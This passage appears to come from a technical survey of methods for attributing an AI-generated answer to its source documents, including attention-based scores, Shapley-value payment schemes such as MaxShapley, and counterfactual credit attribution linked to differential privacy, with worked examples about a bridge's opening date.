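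Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human annotations of answers in five languages. It matched the annotations in 86.7% of cases after calibration on 142 annotated examples, and in 83.4% without calibration. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that classifies whether one text supports another reached 84.2%, but it needed machine translation. Because the annotators judged support, the comparison again partly tests whether the causes of an answer also support it, and the researchers don't present the result as proof that MIRAGE finds the true causes.

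Reading attention weights takes less compute than calculating gradients. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, small components that each set how much the model draws on every earlier token when predicting the next. Averaging their weights gives a simple estimate of what the model used. This worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini, because many heads attend to text that has nothing to do with the answer.

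Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, scores an item by adding up the attention *a* it receives from every head *h* in every layer ℓ, multiplied by a coefficient θ for that head:

$$\mathrm{score}(s_i) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

AT2 learns its coefficients by removing random parts of the input in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and choosing the values that best predict the effects. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as good as those of a ContextCite-style fit, which needs many runs for each answer. Coefficients learned from general instructions also worked on specific tasks. Because the coefficients are fit to the effects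 of removal, AT2's scores are best understood as fast predictions of those effects.

Other researchers go further and use a single attention head. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identified a head in Vicuna that attends cleanly to the context words the model is about to copy. This method suits answers that repeat a phrase from a document, but there is no reason to expect it to work for a summary that draws on several documents.

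The access that each method requires often decides which one an operator can use:

| Method | Work for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | one run per item, plus one | probability of a given text |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs | probability of a given text |
| AttriBoT | up to 300 times less than leave-one-out | stored calculations; a smaller related model |
| ARC-JSD | one run per item, plus one | probabilities of all possible next tokens |
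| MIRAGE | a gradient for each token that depends on the documents | full access to the model |
| AT2 | under half a run, after 64,000 for training | attention weights or the states behind them |

Someone who receives only text from a commercial service can't run any of these methods on the service's model. They could use an open model to estimate how probable the text is with and without each item, but Liu and colleagues tested only proxies from the same family as the model they stood in for.

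### Influence that passes through earlier text

These methods usually hold the earlier sentences of an answer fixed when they score a later one. Suppose the model takes a bridge's opening date from document A and writes "The Ostley Bridge opened in 1931. It was four years old in 1935." Removing document A barely lowers the probability of the second sentence, because the first sentence already contains the date. Document A therefore gets little credit for the second sentence, even though the age depends on it.

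*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises the common practice of scoring each token separately and adding up the scores, because it discards this indirect influence. The loss is greater when a model reasons at length before answering, or when an agent works through many steps that each rely on the output of the previous one.

*Tokengeist* (2026) deals with this by working backwards from the final statement. It finds what influenced that statement, and if that was text the model had written earlier, it finds what influenced that text, and so on until it reaches a source outside the model. With ContextCite scores for Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of original sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. Attention-based scores did better still, finding 89.5 to 94.1% of the sources in one of two sets of agent conversations, compared with 83.2 to 84.5%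 for ContextCite, averaged over four models. ContextCite's 2024 advantage over simple attention therefore doesn't hold in every setting.

### Removal from the input and removal from the database

All these methods remove items from the model's input, but they do so in different ways. ContextCite deletes the text, so whatever follows moves up, while AT2 leaves the text in place and prevents the model from attending to it. In both cases, the model has one fewer document to work with.

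With a retrieval system, one can also delete the document from the database and run the search again. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) describes the retriever as a function of the question and the whole database, and the generator as a function of the question and the retrieved documents. Deleting a document from the database can therefore change the rest of the generator's input. If the system always retrieves three documents and one of them is deleted, the document that ranked fourth is retrieved too.

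Suppose the database holds a fourth document about the bridge, a newspaper report that also dates the opening to October 1931. The retriever ranked it just below document C. Deleting document A from the input leaves B and C, and the probability of the answer falls from 0.95 to 0.50, for a score of 0.64. If A is deleted from the database instead, the newspaper report takes its place in the input, so the probability stays at about 0.95 and the score is close to zero. Deleting A from the database can also give the higher score. If the newspaper report wrongly gave the year as 1932 and the probability fell to 0.20, the score would be log(0.95/0.20), or 1.56.

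A developer who wants to know why the model wrote 1931 should delete the document from the input, because this tests how the model used the text it had. An operator deciding whether to keep licensing document A should delete it from the database, because this shows what users would lose if it were no longer available. An author's work that is easy to replace would look important in the first experiment but dispensable in the second. ContextCite, AttriBoT and the other methods here measure only the effect of deleting text from the input.

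### What the retriever ranks highly and what the model uses

Randl and colleagues built a framework called RAG-E to check whether a document's position in the search results indicates how much it contributed to the generated text. They combined two retrievers with three language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and gave each model the retriever's ten highest-ranked documents, in order. To measure how much the model used each document, they removed many subsets of the documents and computed approximate Shapley values, which average a document's effect over those subsets.

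The two rankings often disagreed. In 16 to 77.5% of questions, depending on the combination and the dataset, the retriever's first choice was not among the three documents the model used most. In 15 to 83%, the document the model used most was outside the retriever's top three. With ten documents, both figures would be 70% if the rankings were unrelated. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikipedia, the rankings agreed no more often than chance for the Llama and Qwen models with either retriever, but considerably more often for Gemma. Agreement was highest on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers scattered over different passages.

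The models also tended to use a document heavily or hardly at all. RAG-E's measure of agreement, WARG, therefore sorts the documents into used and unused. It takes the average retrieval score of the used documents, subtracts the average for the unused ones, and divides by the largest difference possible for that number of used documents. Suppose three documents have retrieval scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model uses only one. WARG is 1 if it uses the first, 0 if it uses the second and −1 if it uses the third.

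Answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG score as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI. Good agreement may help the model answer correctly, but easy questions could also produce both. The passages were short, averaging 50 to 90 words, and the amount of disagreement may be different with long documents. Some of the disagreement may also be harmless, since a model that finds the same fact in two documents doesn't need the one the retriever ranked first. But in many of these systems, an operator who credited documents by their search rank would credit some that had little effect on the answer.

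## Credit as a fair share of the answer's value

If a platform sets aside ten cents for the documents behind an answer, the documents' shares must add up to ten cents. Leave-one-out scores are a poor basis for this because they don't add up to the value of the answer. In the bridge example, removing document A lowers the probability of the answer by 0.45 (from 0.95 to 0.50), and removing document B lowers it by 0.07 (to 0.88). These add up to 0.52, but the two documents together raised the probability by 0.68, from 0.27 to 0.95. The missing 0.16 is the part of the increase that either document could provide without the other.

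Leave-one-out scores are misleading when documents overlap completely. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes two documents with the same excellent content and a third with nothing useful. All three score about zero, yet a platform that dropped both good documents would lose all of the answer's value.

The platform could rescale the scores until they added up, but it would then have to explain to a dissatisfied author why it had chosen that rule over any other. Supporters of the Shapley value instead start with the principles that a fair division should follow, then look for a rule that satisfies them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published such a rule in 1953 for games in which several players earn something together. Here, the players are the documents, and together they earn the value of the answer.

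### The Shapley value

The rule needs a utility function *U*, which gives a number to every subset of the items. Imagine that the items arrive one at a time in random order, and that each one gets credit for the amount by which it raises the utility when it arrives. An item's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ U(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi}) \big]$$

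There are *m* items, π is one order, and *P*ᵢ^π is the set of items that arrive before item *i* in that order. Many orders put the same set *S* ahead of item *i*, so one can also group them and sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!} \big[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the items in *S* come before item *i*.

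In the bridge example, the utility of a set of documents is the probability of "The Ostley Bridge opened in 1931" given those documents, minus 0.27, its probability with no documents. Document A alone is worth 0.61, B alone is worth 0.23, the two together are worth 0.68, and C never adds anything.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0 |
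| C, A, B | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0 |

The averages add up to 0.68, so they account for the full value. Document A gets more credit when it is added before B than after it, and averaging splits the overlap of 0.16 evenly between them.

### The four axioms

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

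- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the utility of the full set.
- **Symmetry:** two items get the same share if they would add the same amount to every subset of the others.
- **Null player:** an item that never changes the utility gets nothing, like document C.
- **Additivity:** if the utility is the sum of two utilities, an item's share is the sum of its shares under each.

Leave-one-out scores satisfy the last three axioms but not efficiency, as Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) note in *MAXSHAPLEY*. The first three axioms are close to what most people would mean by a fair division. Additivity looks more like a mathematical convenience, but it lets a platform compute shares one question at a time and add them up at the end of the month. Without it, an author's total could depend on how the platform organised its accounts.

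### Estimating the shares

An exact calculation requires the utility of every subset of documents. Three documents have eight subsets, eight have 256, and twenty have more than a million. For many utility functions, a language model has to write a new answer for each subset, and a second model has to grade it.

The simplest shortcut is to average over a sample of the orders. The typical error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Pairing each order with its reverse helps, because an item that comes early in one comes late in the other. In the bridge example, a single pair (A, B, C and C, B, A) gives the exact answer. Another variant stops partway through an order once the utility is close to its maximum, and assumes the remaining items would add nothing.

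KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes a different route. They designed it to explain how the inputs of any machine-learning model affect a prediction, but it works for documents too. Like ContextCite, it evaluates a number of subsets and fits a weighted sum with one coefficient per item. The difference is in how much each subset counts. For *m* items, a subset *S* has the weight

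$$\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|S|}\,|S|\,(m-|S|)}$$

With eight documents, a subset of one or seven has a weight of 1/8, while a subset of four has a weight of 1/160. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which guarantees efficiency by forcing the coefficients to add up to the total. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when every subset is included. Using only a sample of subsets gives an estimate of those values.

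This result depends on the weights. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that other weightings produce different, but still recognisable, averages. ContextCite treats all subsets as equally likely, so even without its LASSO penalty, its coefficients would not generally be Shapley values or add up to the value of the answer.

### Choosing what to divide

The axioms determine the shares only after someone has chosen a utility function, and they don't specify which one to choose. The table shows how five reasonable utility functions would divide the credit for the bridge answer.

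| Utility | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 78% | 22% |
| Log-probability of the original answer | 72% | 28% |
| Log-odds of the original answer | 75% | 25% |
| A judge's grade of a new answer | 80% | 20% |
| Best support for the statement | 70% | 30% |

The top three rows use the same four probabilities as before. The fourth row assumes that the model, given only B, writes that the bridge was finished in 1931. It also assumes that a judge gives this answer 0.4, any answer written with A 1, and an answer written with neither 0. The fifth row assumes that A fully supports the statement (1.0), that B supports it fairly well (0.6), and that a subset is worth as much as its best source. All five divisions satisfy the four axioms.

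An advantage of using the likelihood of the original answer is that it measures the text the user saw. Randl and colleagues calculate it separately for each token, so they can credit different documents for different words. But the計算 requires access to the model's probabilities, and documents get credit for making the answer likely whether or not it was right. If document B caused the model to write 1928 incorrectly, B would get a large share of the credit, which would be a poor reason to pay its author.

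Grading a new answer comes closer to what users value. The model writes an answer from each subset of documents, and a judge (usually another language model) scores it for correctness, completeness or whatever else the platform cares about. This works with any commercial model because it requires only text. A document that makes the answer worse can receive a negative share. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found this to be rare and suggest dropping such a document from the set for that question. The main drawbacks are the cost and that the judge mostly grades answers no user saw.

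Measuring how much each source supports the answer takes much less compute, because it doesn't require generating new answers. But with support as the utility, the Shapley value divides corroborative credit, so a document would receive a full share even if the model had answered from parametric memory.

Quite different payment policies can be justified on the same mathematical basis. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues imagine a reader who reads news articles one at a time and gains only from facts she hasn't already seen. If the order is random and every new fact is worth the same, the publishers that reported a fact split its value equally. If the reader gains nothing until she has the complete story, credit shifts towards publishers whose facts nobody else has. If she reads in order of publication, the first publisher of each fact gets all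 the credit for it. Fixing the order in this way gives up symmetry, because two publishers with identical articles no longer get the same share. In a test on 1,974 search queries about a heavily covered news story, crediting the first publisher raised the share of established outlets from 42% to between 46% and 50%.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) also observes that there is no agreed measure of fairness. A platform that uses the Shapley value still has to judge what an answer is worth, but it has to make that judgment explicit.

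### MaxShapley

Patel and colleagues designed a utility function whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Their method, MaxShapley, needs only the question, the retrieved sources and the finished answer.

1. A language model breaks the answer into key points and removes redundant ones. One question in their tests asks what government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* held. The answer has two key points, that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.
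2. The model scores how well each source supports each key point, from 0 (no support) to 1 (complete support). A source that is merely on the same topic should get 0.
3. For any subset of sources, each key point counts for as much as its best supporting source in that subset.
4. The software computes the exact Shapley values for each key point and adds them up.

If *v*ᵢⱼ is the support that source *i* gives to key point *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that key point, the utility of a subset *I* is

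$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{ij}$$

All key points had equal weight in the experiments. The sum gives sources credit for covering different parts of an answer, and the maximum divides credit among sources that cover the same part. Additivity lets the software treat each key point as a separate game.

Suppose a guidebook replaces document C in the bridge example and says only that the bridge dates from between the two world wars. For the key point that the bridge opened in 1931, the guidebook might score 0.2, document B 0.6 and document A 1.0. Any of the three could provide the first 0.2 of support, so they share the credit for it equally. Only A and B could provide the next 0.4, so they split that credit equally, and A gets all the credit for the last 0.4.

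| Part of the scale | Guidebook | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Share | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.667 |

In general, the software sorts the *m* scores from lowest to highest, with *v*₀ = 0, and gives the source in position *r*

$$\phi_r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}}{m-\ell+1}$$

Sorting takes almost no time, even for many sources. Nearly all the computation is in the scoring, which takes one model call for each pair of a source and a key point, or 12 calls for six sources and two key points. An exact calculation with a judge would have to generate and grade an answer for each of the 64 subsets of those six sources.

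Under this utility, a second source that fully supports a key point adds no value, so two such sources get half the credit each. A platform that wants to reward independent confirmation can use a variant in which each additional source adds a fraction λ of the first source's value. With λ = 0.5, two fully supporting sources would together be worth 1.5 and get 0.75 each. Patel and colleagues warn that this variant could also reward copies of the same article.

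The evaluation of MaxShapley used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, with six sources per question. Because the original labels were unreliable, two annotators relabeled which sources were relevant and settled disagreements by discussion. The main measure was the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources that both the method and the annotators selected, divided by the number that either selected. If two sources are relevant and a method picks one of them and one irrelevant source, its score is 1/3.

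With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, MaxShapley scored 0.88 on MuSiQue while using 5.4% of the tokens that the exact calculation needed. KernelSHAP, the most accurate Shapley approximation in an earlier comparison by Nematov and co-workers, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar score. Leave-one-out scored only 0.52 on HotpotQA. MaxShapley's rankings correlated strongly with those of the exact calculation on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but only moderately on MS MARCO, where the sources often confused even people.

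These results can't show that MaxShapley divides credit in the right proportions, because the only labels are "relevant" and "irrelevant". MaxShapley also scored lower on harder questions. Its average on all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set, some of which require up to five reasoning steps, was lower than on the annotated sample, though still above 0.70.

### Valuing product reviews

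Ye and Yoganarasimhan kept the utility that takes more computation, a judge's grade of a new text, and looked for a way to calculate with it that takes less. They wrote two questions about each of 24 Amazon products, such as "How is the quality of the wireless controller?" For each question, the system retrieved the eight most relevant reviews. GPT-4o then wrote a summary from each of the 255 non-empty subsets of those reviews and graded each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how well it covered the relevant information. The average grade was the utility, and they set the value of no reviews at zero.

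Of the eight controller reviews, the most valuable received a share of 1.83. The reviewer wrote that this controller worked, unlike one bought on eBay. A review about fast shipping and a happy grandson received 0.17. The eight shares add up to 9.0, so the full summary's grade is 9.0.

This exact calculation cost about $1.30 per question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a search engine with 400 million queries a month would spend $520 million a month on it, and more than $8 million even with a much cheaper model.

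Their alternative, Cluster Shapley, assumes that similar reviews should earn similar amounts. It turns each review into a vector, groups reviews whose vectors are close, and treats each group as a single item. It then computes exact Shapley values for the groups and divides each group's value equally among its members. In the controller example, the eight reviews formed six groups, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price but gave few details had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53, and the method gave each of them 0.58.

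The maximum distance allowed within a group controls the trade-off between accuracy and computation. The table compares several settings of this distance with two simple rules: dividing the value equally, and dividing it in proportion to each review's similarity to the question. The average review was worth 1.08.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Cost relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
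| Equal split | 0.328 | 158% | almost none |
| Split by relevance | 0.337 | 32% | almost none |
| Cluster Shapley, very large groups | 0.231 | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, medium groups | 0.191 | 21% | 18% |
| Cluster Shapley, small groups | 0.091 | 12% | 60% |

When few subsets were evaluated, Cluster Shapley had an error of about 0.2, while order sampling, its truncated variant and KernelSHAP all had errors above 0.4. The advantage disappeared beyond about 150 subsets, when most groups contained a single review.

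Ye and Yoganarasimhan conclude that the simple rules are highly unfair, and they emphasise the 158% error for an equal split. But percentage errors give a lot of weight to reviews that are worth very little. By mean absolute error, the equal split is slightly better than the split by relevance, and both are off by about 30% of an average review's value, which is still substantial. All these figures also treat the Shapley values under GPT-4o's grades as the truth, so they measure how closely each method matches GPT-4o's grading of the summaries.

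### A different principle of fairness

A principled division need not follow Shapley's principles. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, argue that a platform should prioritize giving creators a reason to stay. They start from the core, another idea from game theory. A division is in the core if every group of creators gets at least as much as it could have earned without the others. Often no such division exists. For example, if two documents could each answer the question alone, each document's creator can claim the full value. Harris and colleagues therefore use the least core, which minimizes the largest shortfall of any group.

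This can lead to different shares. In the example with the guidebook, A could have earned 1.0 alone and B could have earned 0.6, but there is only 1.0 to divide. The best compromise leaves A and B each 0.3 short, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. The guidebook gets nothing, because it could have earned only 0.2 alone and its shortfall is therefore smaller than the others'. Its Shapley value, by comparison, is 0.067.

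The least core makes sense if creators can really withdraw in groups, as publishers with a joint licence might. The Shapley value, which gives a small reward for a small contribution, seems fairer for individual reviewers, who can't easily organise. Neither rule accounts for what a document cost to produce. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that an article from a war zone may cost far more to write than one about a local film screening, yet earn the same share.

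### When the judge is wrong

The shares are only as accurate as the grades they are computed from. A language model usually supplies the utility, and if it grades badly, its errors become errors of credit. If every grade is within δ of the correct one, the difference between two grades can be wrong by up to 2δ, and so can a Shapley value, which is an average of such differences. In the Amazon experiment, errors of half a point on the ten-point scale could in the worst case shift a review's share by a full point, which is nearly the value of an average review.

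Random errors are easier to deal with. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan repeated both the summarizing and the grading for the same sets of reviews, 47% of the variance in the scores came from the grading and 53% from differences between the summaries. Averaging four gradings of the same summaries reduced the variance of the Shapley values from about 0.25 to 0.05. It did not reduce the variation between summaries, because the main experiment used only one summary for each subset. Calculating Shapley values also averages out some of the error, because each value combines many grades. When Claude replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the two models' rankings of the summaries had a correlation of 0.79, but the resulting Shapley values had a correlation of 0.92.

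Systematic errors are more serious because averaging doesn't remove them. Patel and colleagues found two answers that both correctly identified Connie May Fowler as a memoirist and cited the same books. The judge gave 0.3 to the one that said she was "definitely" a memoirist and 1.0 to the other, which left out that word and differed in a few other small ways. The grades were the same in all ten runs. The model had written the higher-graded answer after receiving one additional, irrelevant source, so in that comparison the source would have appeared to add 0.7 to the answer's value.

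MaxShapley reduces this problem by asking the judge a narrower question, whether a source supports a statement, instead of having it grade rewritten answers. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, it agreed with the human annotators better than the exact calculation did, even though the exact calculation's judge could see a reference answer where one was available. But mistakes in the support scores still affect the shares. If the judge scored document B at 0.3 instead of 0.6 in the guidebook example, B's share would fall from 0.267 to 0.117 and A's would rise from 0.667 to 0.817, although nothing about A had changed.

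A judge can also grade almost every subset of sources correctly and still cause the value to be divided badly. Harris and colleagues show this with a case in which an answer needs every source in one half of the set and none in the other. Suppose there are twenty sources, and the judge's only mistake is to grade any subset containing all ten useless sources as sufficient. It then misgrades only about one subset in a thousand. But the two halves are now interchangeable in the grades, so both the Shapley value and the least core, with ties broken in favour of equality, give half the value to sources that contributed nothing. Checking a random sample of grades would probably miss the error, so an auditor should concentrate on the subsets that most affect the shares.

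How much this matters depends on what the shares are for. If a platform adds them up over millions of answers, random errors will largely cancel, but a consistent preference for a certain writing style will keep moving money from some authors to others. Agreement between two language models can't rule out such a preference, because they may share it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that they have not yet compared their judge with human readers, and note that a platform that has user ratings could use them as the utility instead.

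## Credit as a guarantee that uncredited items made little difference

Yes-or-no credit doesn't require anyone to judge what an answer is worth. The system guarantees that when it doesn't credit a document, its output is almost as likely as it would have been without that document.

Livni and colleagues base the guarantee on the principle that a human author who doesn't acknowledge an earlier work should have been able to write their own without knowing of it. They quote a 1991 US Supreme Court decision, which gives the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and compose the same poem. Both poems are original because neither poet copied. The credit due therefore depends on how a text was written, and can differ between two identical texts.

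Because a language model samples at random, it could produce almost any text without a given document, if only with a tiny probability. "Able to write it" is therefore too imprecise, and the guarantee is based on comparing the probability of the text with and without the document.

### How close two distributions are

Let *P* and *Q* be two probability distributions over the texts that a system might produce. They are (ε, δ)-close if, for every set *E* of possible outputs,

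$$P(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q(E) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad Q(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(E) + \delta$$

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by about 10%, and at ε = 0.69 one can be twice the other. δ is a fixed amount by which a probability can exceed that limit. If δ is zero, anything possible under one distribution must also be possible under the other. If both ε and δ are zero, the distributions are identical.

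The condition covers every text the model could write, including unlikely ones. In the bridge example, removing document A lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.95 to 0.50, a factor of 1.9. But the probability of some other answer rises from 0.05 to 0.50, a factor of ten, so with δ = 0 the two distributions count as close only if ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Removing document B lowers the probability of "1931" only to 0.88, but it makes other answers 2.4 times as likely, so ε must be at least ln 2.4, or about 0.88, even though B's leave-one-out score was just 0.08.

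Differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy in data analysis, uses the same notion of closeness. An algorithm is differentially private if removing any one record from any dataset leaves the distribution of its outputs (ε, δ)-close to the original. Someone who sees the output then has trouble telling whether the record was there. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any test that is equally reliable whether or not the record was there will be wrong at least 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

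### Counterfactual credit attribution

Livni and colleagues relax differential privacy by demanding closeness only for the items that a system doesn't credit. They call the result counterfactual credit attribution (CCA). The system *A* takes a set of documents *S* and returns a text together with a credit set *C*. For every possible *S* and every document *s*ᵢ in it, the system must either credit *s*ᵢ every time or satisfy

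$$A(S) \text{ given that } s_i \notin C \;\;\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\;\; A(S \setminus \{s_i\})$$

The left side is the distribution of outputs in which the system did not credit the document. The right side is what the system would have produced if it had never had the document.

Suppose the bridge system answers the question 100 times with all its documents. About 95 answers say 1931 and five say something else. Without document A, the split would be 50 to 50. To satisfy CCA exactly for A, the system can credit A in 90 of the 95 answers that say 1931 and in none of the others. That leaves ten uncredited answers, five of each kind, which is the same even split as without A. (This treats all other answers as a single outcome and ignores the credit that B might get.)

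Five answers now say 1931 without crediting A, although they are word for word the same as the 90 that credit it. They can omit the credit because the model would often have written 1931 from document B alone. The guarantee covers the system's behaviour over many answers, so nobody can check it by looking at one.

Crediting A in all 95 answers that say 1931 breaks the guarantee. The only uncredited answers would then be the five that say something else, whereas without A half of the answers would say 1931. No value of ε can make those two distributions close unless δ is at least 0.5. Crediting A in all 100 answers is allowed, because the condition exempts a document that the system always credits.

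Lawyers may not accept the excuse that the model would often have written the same text anyway. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) discusses a similar definition, near access-freeness, which compares a model with one that never had access to a given copyrighted work. Critics object that people who copy a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. The objection seems to apply equally to CCA, particularly when a database holds several copies of one text.

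### Crediting everything and crediting nothing

A system that always credits every document satisfies CCA no matter how it uses them, though such credit is useless.

At the other extreme, a system that never credits anything satisfies CCA only if it is differentially private. Conversely, as Cohen observes, a differentially private algorithm never has to credit its inputs under this definition. But retrieval is useful largely because a single document can greatly change the output, and differential privacy prevents that.

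*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that attempt such a guarantee. One design randomly divides the retrieved documents into groups, runs the model on each group, and chooses each token by a vote among the groups, with random noise added so that no single document can decide the result. This suits facts that appear in many documents, but if only document A gives the opening date, the groups without it can outvote the group that has it. The system mostly needed an ε of at least 10 per answer to outperform the same model without documents. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows a single document to make a text up to about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as likely.

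Every token that draws on the documents uses some of the allowance. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reduces this use by letting the model write without the documents wherever it is confident. The model consults them only for the other tokens, and the noise protects only the difference they make to its prediction. Once an answer has used up its allowance, the model finishes it without the documents.

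Differential privacy also rules out showing sources. Zhang points out that a system that displays document A can't do so once A is removed from the database, so the probability of seeing A drops from 1 to 0, and the two output distributions are not close for any δ below 1. CCA avoids this conflict because it compares only the outputs that don't credit A, so the system can name A in the others.

### Learning while crediting a few examples

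Livni and colleagues first applied CCA to algorithms that learn a rule from examples. Their illustration is the support vector machine, which separates two groups of labelled points, such as spam and ordinary email, with the straight line (or, in more dimensions, the flat surface) that leaves the widest gap between them. The few points at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the line's position. Deleting any other point and rerunning the algorithm doesn't change the line. A system that credits the support vectors therefore satisfies CCA with ε = δ = 0, even if it credits only three points out of thousands.

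The line would also stay in place if someone deleted all the other points at once. Livni and colleagues call this property group-counterfactuality. It is stronger than CCA, which covers removing only one uncredited item at a time.

Their main theorem extends the result from straight lines to any class of yes-or-no rules that an algorithm can learn from random examples. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its rules are. A variant of AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into a strong one, can learn the class from *n* examples with ε = δ = 0 while crediting a number of them that grows only in proportion to *d* log *n*. Doubling *n* therefore adds only a fixed amount to the number credited.

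Whether the number credited has to grow with *n* at all was left open, and Livni and colleagues linked the question to a problem from the 1980s about compressing samples. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) made a large advance on that problem, with a proof found by a team of AI agents. It shows that one can always recover the labels of an entire sample from a small part of it, whose size depends only on *d* and grows roughly as *d*². This doesn't immediately answer the question about credit, because the method uses the whole sample to decide which examples to keep. Deleting an example that it didn't keep could change that choice and therefore the learned rule.

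CCA also places few limits on how the system chooses whom to credit. For example, removing one support vector can move the line and change which other points support it. Livni and colleagues considered a stricter definition that requires the choice itself to be differentially private, but it offers little benefit. For a class of rules that cannot be learned with differential privacy, a learner under the stricter definition must credit at least on the order of 1/α examples, where α is its target error rate. If it credited *d* times that many, it could learn from the credited examples alone.

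### Applying the guarantee to generated text

Cohen and Zhang adapted CCA from learning algorithms to language models in May 2026. In their version, *S* is a retrieval database or a set of worked examples, and the system takes a prompt as well as the documents. The condition must hold for every prompt.

An ordinary retrieval system can meet this condition exactly by crediting every document it retrieves. Suppose the retriever scores each document separately against the question and passes the three highest-scoring ones to the model. Deleting any other document from the database leaves those three in place, so the model receives the same input and the distribution of answers doesn't change. The retrieved documents correspond to the support vectors. If the database holds a million documents, crediting three rules out nearly all of them, though in the bridge example one of the three would be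 the irrelevant document C.

CCA is therefore easy to satisfy for documents that never reach the model, but difficult to satisfy while crediting only some of the documents the model receives. Cohen and Zhang examined two natural ways of doing this and found a serious obstacle to each.

### Why credit for each token does not add up

One approach is to build the guarantee token by token. This works for differential privacy because the ε values add up. If each of 200 tokens has an ε of 0.05, the whole text has an ε of at most 10. The guarantee gets weaker as the text gets longer, but bounding ε for each token is enough to bound it for the whole text. The equivalent for CCA would be a next-token predictor that returns a credit set with each token. The credit set for the text would then contain every document credited at any step.

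Cohen and Zhang disproved this with a small example that has one document and two tokens, *a* and *b*. The predictor writes two tokens and stops.

| Text so far | Next token with the document | Next token without it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | *a* (10%) or *b* (90%), no credit | *a* (10%) or *b* (90%) |
| *a* | *a* with credit (50%) or *b* without credit (50%) | *b* |
| *b* | *a*, always with credit | *a* |

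Each row satisfies CCA with ε = δ = 0. At the first token, the document makes no difference and gets no credit. After *a*, the only token the predictor writes without credit is *b*, which is also what it would write without the document. After *b*, it always credits the document, so the condition doesn't apply.

Running the predictor twice gives these texts:

| Text | With the document | Without it |
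|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 5%, credited | never |
| *ab* | 5%, uncredited | 10% |
| *ba* | 90%, credited | 90% |

When the system doesn't credit the document, the text is always *ab*. Without the document, *ab* has a probability of only 0.1. If δ is zero, ε must therefore be at least ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.3, even though it was zero for every token. Making *a* rarer as a first token raises this minimum without limit.

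The text *ba* is a worse case because it has a probability of 0.9 without the document but never appears among the uncredited texts. Zero times *e*^ε is still zero, so no finite ε is enough unless δ is at least 0.9.

The problem comes from looking only at the uncredited texts. The first token is *b* nine times out of ten, regardless of the document. But every text that begins with *b* gets a credit at the next step, so only texts that begin with *a* can remain uncredited. Conditioning on "no credit" therefore selects among first tokens, even though the document had no influence on them. Each row of the first table avoids this because it is conditional on the text so far.

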